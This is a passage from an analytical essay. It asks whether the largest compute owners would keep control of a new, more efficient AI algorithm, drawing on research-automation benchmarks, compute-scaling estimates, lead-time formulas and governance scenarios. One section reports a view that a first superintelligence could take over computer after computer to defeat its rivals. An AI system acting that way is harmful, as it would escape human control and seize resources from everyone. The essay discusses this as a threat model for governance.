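$$M = \frac{\text{computation the expert needed to reach a given score}}{\text{computation the model needed to reach it}}$$

The best model, Opus 5.5, had an $M$ of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025, the best models' $M$ has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecast of AI progress, the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The new date assumes that the trend will continue and that it holds for research at the leading companies.

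The models' final results have improved much more slowly. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Efficient experimentation saves computation on a problem whose answer is within reach, but finding a new learning algorithm requires getting further than anyone has before. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. They gave each model its problem, so TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can recognise which problem is worth solving.

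The division of labour is similar in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists Muon, an optimizer that cut the training time by 21% in 2024, as a deep contribution made by people. Four recent improvements carry a note that AI systems helped. In a separate task, an AI system made a piece of GPU code more than 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was better executed.

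These results come from systems that are improving quickly, and Epoch AI's test covers only one invention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes creativity and judgment as current weaknesses that better training might overcome, after which limits on computing power or the need for real-world experiments could still slow research. The search for a brain-like algorithm would require especially good judgment. Early versions would probably perform worse than the LLMs running the experiments, so a researcher that drops an idea after a few bad results, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO, would drop the algorithm too.

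## Whether the large compute owners would stay in control

The large compute owners, meaning the few companies and states with the biggest AI clusters, could lose control of a new algorithm in several ways. Somebody else might find it first, or the owners might find it themselves and then fall behind. They might also stay ahead for years but be unable to stop a less careful group from building its own version. If the system is dangerous, the power to stop others matters most, and companies have little of it without a government's help.

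### Waiting for LLMs to stall

Scott Alexander wrote Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) for people who think that LLMs can never become general AI and that general AI is therefore far away. He estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $T$ years will probably last about $T$ more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting longer than another $t$ years is

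$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the chance of an idea that big is 50% within sixteen years and 25% within about five. The rule uses no knowledge of AI research beyond those dates. Alexander suspects the real wait will be shorter, because the number of researchers has grown so fast.

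He also expects the existing companies to take up the new idea quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. The clusters now exist, so any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could soon give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain. Alexander doesn't expect the companies to make that bet while LLMs keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, he predicts that they will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and that progress will then continue from where LLMs left off.

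On this account, owning the hardware matters more than having the idea. But this assumes that the right proposal is among those the companies already have, and Alexander names no candidates. His view of their incentives also suggests that most of the serious work on alternatives may happen outside these companies as long as LLMs keep improving. On Byrnes's fastest timeline, a small project could reach superintelligence before the companies' few months of confusion were over.

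### Do good ideas need big experiments?

A large cluster would help its owner find the algorithm if early versions work only at great scale, as Greenblatt expects, or if small experiments give misleading results. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found some evidence that small experiments do mislead. It divides past advances into those that depend on large amounts of computation and those that help at any scale, then tests both kinds in a small model. The compute-dependent advances had no effect or slightly harmed the model, even though they have tended to be the most important, so a researcher with a few GPUs could have tried one and dropped it.

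An error in early scaling research was also hard to detect in small experiments. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published rules for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more text. The rules gave too little to text, and the Chinchilla paper corrected them only in 2022. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the correction took this long because the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs.

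However, many important ideas came from modest experiments. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing resources the original experiments required. The original transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and one machine with eight GPUs, much slower than today's. A group limited to eight H100s, or to the amount of computation that trained GPT-2, could have developed about half of the 36 innovations.

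These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything companies have kept secret, so the real requirements were higher. The amount of computation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. Barnett calculates that if the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. That is far beyond the reach of most university groups, but well below what the largest companies use to train their models.

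### How far past gains depended on scale

Whoever finds an algorithm, the benefit may go mostly to those with the most hardware. In a revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, for training runs as large as those of 2023. The figure is roughly a product of three gains:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

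Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed a factor of 352 to the total gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else they counted only 2.6. The first two gains depend on how much compute a developer uses, and together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained a factor of about 20 from all the new algorithms together, less than the factor of 32 expected from ten years of cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large budgets, and that limits on computation would slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use.

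The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended the trend to training runs of about 10²² FLOP. At that scale, a small error in the slope of the LSTM's trend changes the result a lot. Few people have tried to find the best settings for a large LSTM, so it might have done better with as much tuning as the transformer received.

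Forethought uses the earlier version of the paper to estimate how much algorithms would have improved if nobody had trained with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. From 2017 to 2025, they would have become 155 times more efficient, compared with 21,400 times under the actual growth in compute. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning on checkable answers works poorly in small models, though nobody has measured this cleanly.

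All these results come from ordinary deep learning, so they are only indirect evidence about a brain-like algorithm. They show that an idea can take little compute to discover but a lot to exploit. Eight GPUs were enough to discover the transformer, but its advantage over older networks has grown with the size of the training run.

### Does learning from less data take more computation?

Knoche's essay of June 2026 reaches a similar conclusion by reviewing the known ways of learning more from each example. He finds that most of them require extra computation. An agent that practises inside a learned model of its surroundings has to run that model, and a developer who adds synthetic documents has to generate them. Cellular automata were his main example of a method that saves both data and computation, but most of that gain disappeared in later experiments. Knoche expects the remaining improvements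 that need no extra computation to run out, so that further gains in sample efficiency will increasingly require it.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) supports him. It examines how well a model can learn from 200 million tokens of text, Patel's figure for a human upbringing, if computation is unlimited. The best recipe repeated the text, used stronger measures against memorization, enlarged the models and combined several that had trained separately. By extrapolation, the baseline method would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. The researchers then distilled a group of models into a single student one-eighth the group's size, which kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. So the training took a lot of computation, but the finished model could run on fairly little.

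Knoche infers that compute governance (regulating AI through the hardware it needs) will stay relevant. He doubts that anyone will be able to train a general AI with less than about 1,000 times the computing power of today's best consumer GPU. He is much less sure that the use of a finished system could be restricted, because it might run on a consumer GPU, although he thinks it could not improve itself much further on that hardware.

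Knoche's argument works well for improved versions of deep learning. It is weaker for an undiscovered algorithm, because his survey can include only known methods. Fivefold savings are also far too small to explain the human advantage that Patel describes. Nobody knows what accounts for the rest, so nobody can say how much computation it would take. Knoche concedes that he may be unable to imagine the alternatives.

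An efficient learner could also reduce the value of the training data that large companies have already bought. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models have improved mainly through more and better data, and through the computation used to develop it. A company that has paid hundreds of experts to produce examples of each skill has an advantage over a rival whose model needs the same examples. That advantage would be much smaller if the rival's system could learn the skill from a textbook and some practice.

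### How long a lead lasts

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone reach a higher level for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new ability first, and they are already working on the next one when others catch up.

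A simple formula, not from their paper, gives the length of the delay. Suppose the leader can use $k$ times as much computation as a follower, and the amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $a$ each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln a}$$

years, if it learns of the same improvements and neither budget changes.

| Leader's advantage in computation | Requirement falls 3× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
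| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10× | 2.1 years | 9 months | 7 months |
| 100× | 4.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000× | 6.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |

Researchers disagree about which column is right. Older estimates are near 3× per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60× in one analysis and 16× from the median of the same data, and puts the likely figure at about 20×. A commenter on the post objects that the high figure comes mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. The commenter expects a result close to the older estimates if those two models are excluded.

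If the objection holds, the inefficiency that helps large compute owners get a brain-like algorithm first could also shorten their lead. The first version might use far more compute than it needs. If it worked only on an enormous cluster, a large company would probably be first, but the easiest improvements would still be ahead, and each one would let smaller groups run the algorithm.

Large compute owners can protect a lead by keeping their methods secret or by building the system into products that customers find hard to leave. Pilz and colleagues also list ways to lose a lead, including leaks, employees who change companies, theft and the release of a model's weights. A lead can also be lost when performance reaches a ceiling. Once extra performance has no practical use, the leader stops gaining from better algorithms while everyone else catches up. Programs that read handwritten digits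 reached this point in the early 2000s, when they passed 99% accuracy.

### Tens of thousands of possible builders

Byrnes expects that once people know the new algorithm, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He pictures each group using about ten H100s, which he considers affordable, widely available and almost impossible to track. The system he describes would gain nothing from a better teacher, and if it did need one, an open-weight model would probably be good enough.

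If Byrnes's estimates are right, most proposed limits on hardware would not stop such a project. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is fifty times Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10²². Even a limit of eight H100s per group, the strictest hardware cap that Barnett highlights, would only lengthen a two-week run on ten H100s to two and a half weeks. Byrnes thinks it would help only a little for governments to know where every giant data centre was and what it was running.

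He is just as pessimistic about controlling the research. In his view, the dangerous work consists of small experiments that researchers publish openly, and he calls regulating it "a hell of an ask". He points out that the United States once restricted the export of an encryption algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and courts found the restriction unconstitutional. Campaigns against LLMs might even help researchers working on alternatives, who can say that they don't like LLMs either.

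But Byrnes thinks the first superintelligence could defeat or outbid every rival if it chose to, so he doesn't expect power to end up spread among those tens of thousands of groups. Each computer it took over would make it more capable and help it take over more. The large compute owners would then need good security to keep control of their own hardware.

If the large compute owners had time to react, their hardware would give them a huge advantage. Suppose one GPU can run one human-level AI. A project with ten GPUs could then run ten, while a company with 100,000 GPUs could run 100,000 as soon as it got the algorithm. Byrnes and those who expect the companies to stay in control therefore disagree mostly about whether the companies could copy the algorithm before the first system acted.

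### Four scenarios

Much of the disagreement is about whether the new algorithm needs a frontier model as a teacher, and whether more compute keeps making the system more powerful after the breakthrough. The possible answers to these two questions give four scenarios.

| | More computation keeps helping | More computation soon stops helping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Only a frontier model is a good enough teacher** | Large AI companies lead, probably for years | Large AI companies lead until open models catch up, perhaps for months |
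| **An open-weight teacher, or none, is enough** | Anyone might be first, but large compute owners overtake if they have time | Anyone might be first, and others follow within weeks or months |

In the top left, the companies have the teacher, the clusters and a reason to use both. Based on the first two columns of the table of delays, a follower with a hundredth of their computation would be about one and a half to four years behind, and would also need access to a suitable teacher. Rules on clusters could achieve the most here, because governments would have only a few sites to inspect. Rules on model access could slow followers down, but would also make the leading companies more powerful. Restricting publication would add less, because a published method is of little use without the teacher and the hardware. Without government action, one leading company could not stop another, or a foreign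 state.

If the teacher matters but extra computation soon stops helping (top right), the companies' main advantage lasts only until somebody releases a good enough open-weight model, and the best of these are only months behind. A cap on large training runs would do little, because smaller runs would produce a system nearly as good. Delaying the release of weights could gain time, but only until the weights were leaked or stolen. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. The best open models are only about a terabyte, and ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips. The first leaked or stolen copy of the new system could then become the teacher for others.

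In the bottom-left scenario, a small group might well be first. If it published its method, the large compute owners could copy it and run it at a scale the inventors could not afford. DeepSeek needed only about four months to match o1. The inventors would therefore tend to be better off keeping the method secret. Byrnes's view fits this scenario, since he expects more hardware to make the system more powerful, but he thinks the owners might not have four months to catch up. The one way he sees to slow things down deliberately is for a group far ahead of everyone else to keep the algorithm secret and use its lead to run safety tests, which he thinks would gain months at best.

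Rules on model access would achieve almost nothing in that scenario, because people have already downloaded the weights. Rules on clusters could not prevent the first system, but they could limit how powerful later ones became. They would also stay effective for longer than many people assume, if Forethought is right about scale. Suppose a government caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a run at the cap in five years will match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency instead doubles every 13 months, as Forethought calculates for constant computation, it will match a run of only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This slower progress would make a ban on algorithmic research less necessary.

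The opposite policy looks worse. *AI 2040* proposes letting training runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress, but Forethought doubts this would work because larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. Both conclusions assume that future improvements will resemble past ones. The cap would not constrain an algorithm that works best at small scale, and finding one would rarely require large experiments.

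In the bottom-right case, nobody would keep a lead for long. The inventors would be ahead while they kept the secret, and then for the few weeks others needed to train their own systems. Large compute owners could run more copies, which Pilz and colleagues think could help with defence even when everyone's models are equally good. Rules on large clusters and on model access would both fail. That leaves restrictions on research and publication, which would have to be in force before the discovery. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, and notes that few people can currently advance the frontier. But the inventor might be someone nobody had thought to track, and tracking would stop working once AI systems could do the research.

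The evidence on past algorithms favours the left-hand column, where extra computation keeps helping, but it comes from small transformers and LSTMs. It is even less certain whether using a frontier model as the teacher would matter. The best reason to want one is the skills that models gained only recently, but a system that learns quickly from practice could acquire those for itself. I think the bottom left is the most likely outcome, though not by much.

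Governments would have to choose rules before they knew which scenario they were in. Barnett classes new paradigms and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and warns that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He recommends acting early by recording where AI chips are, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and developing ways to check what a cluster is doing without shutting it down. These measures would be most useful if large clusters still matter. If ten H100s are enough, a chip register would have to cover very small buyers. Barnett accepts that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible once a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.
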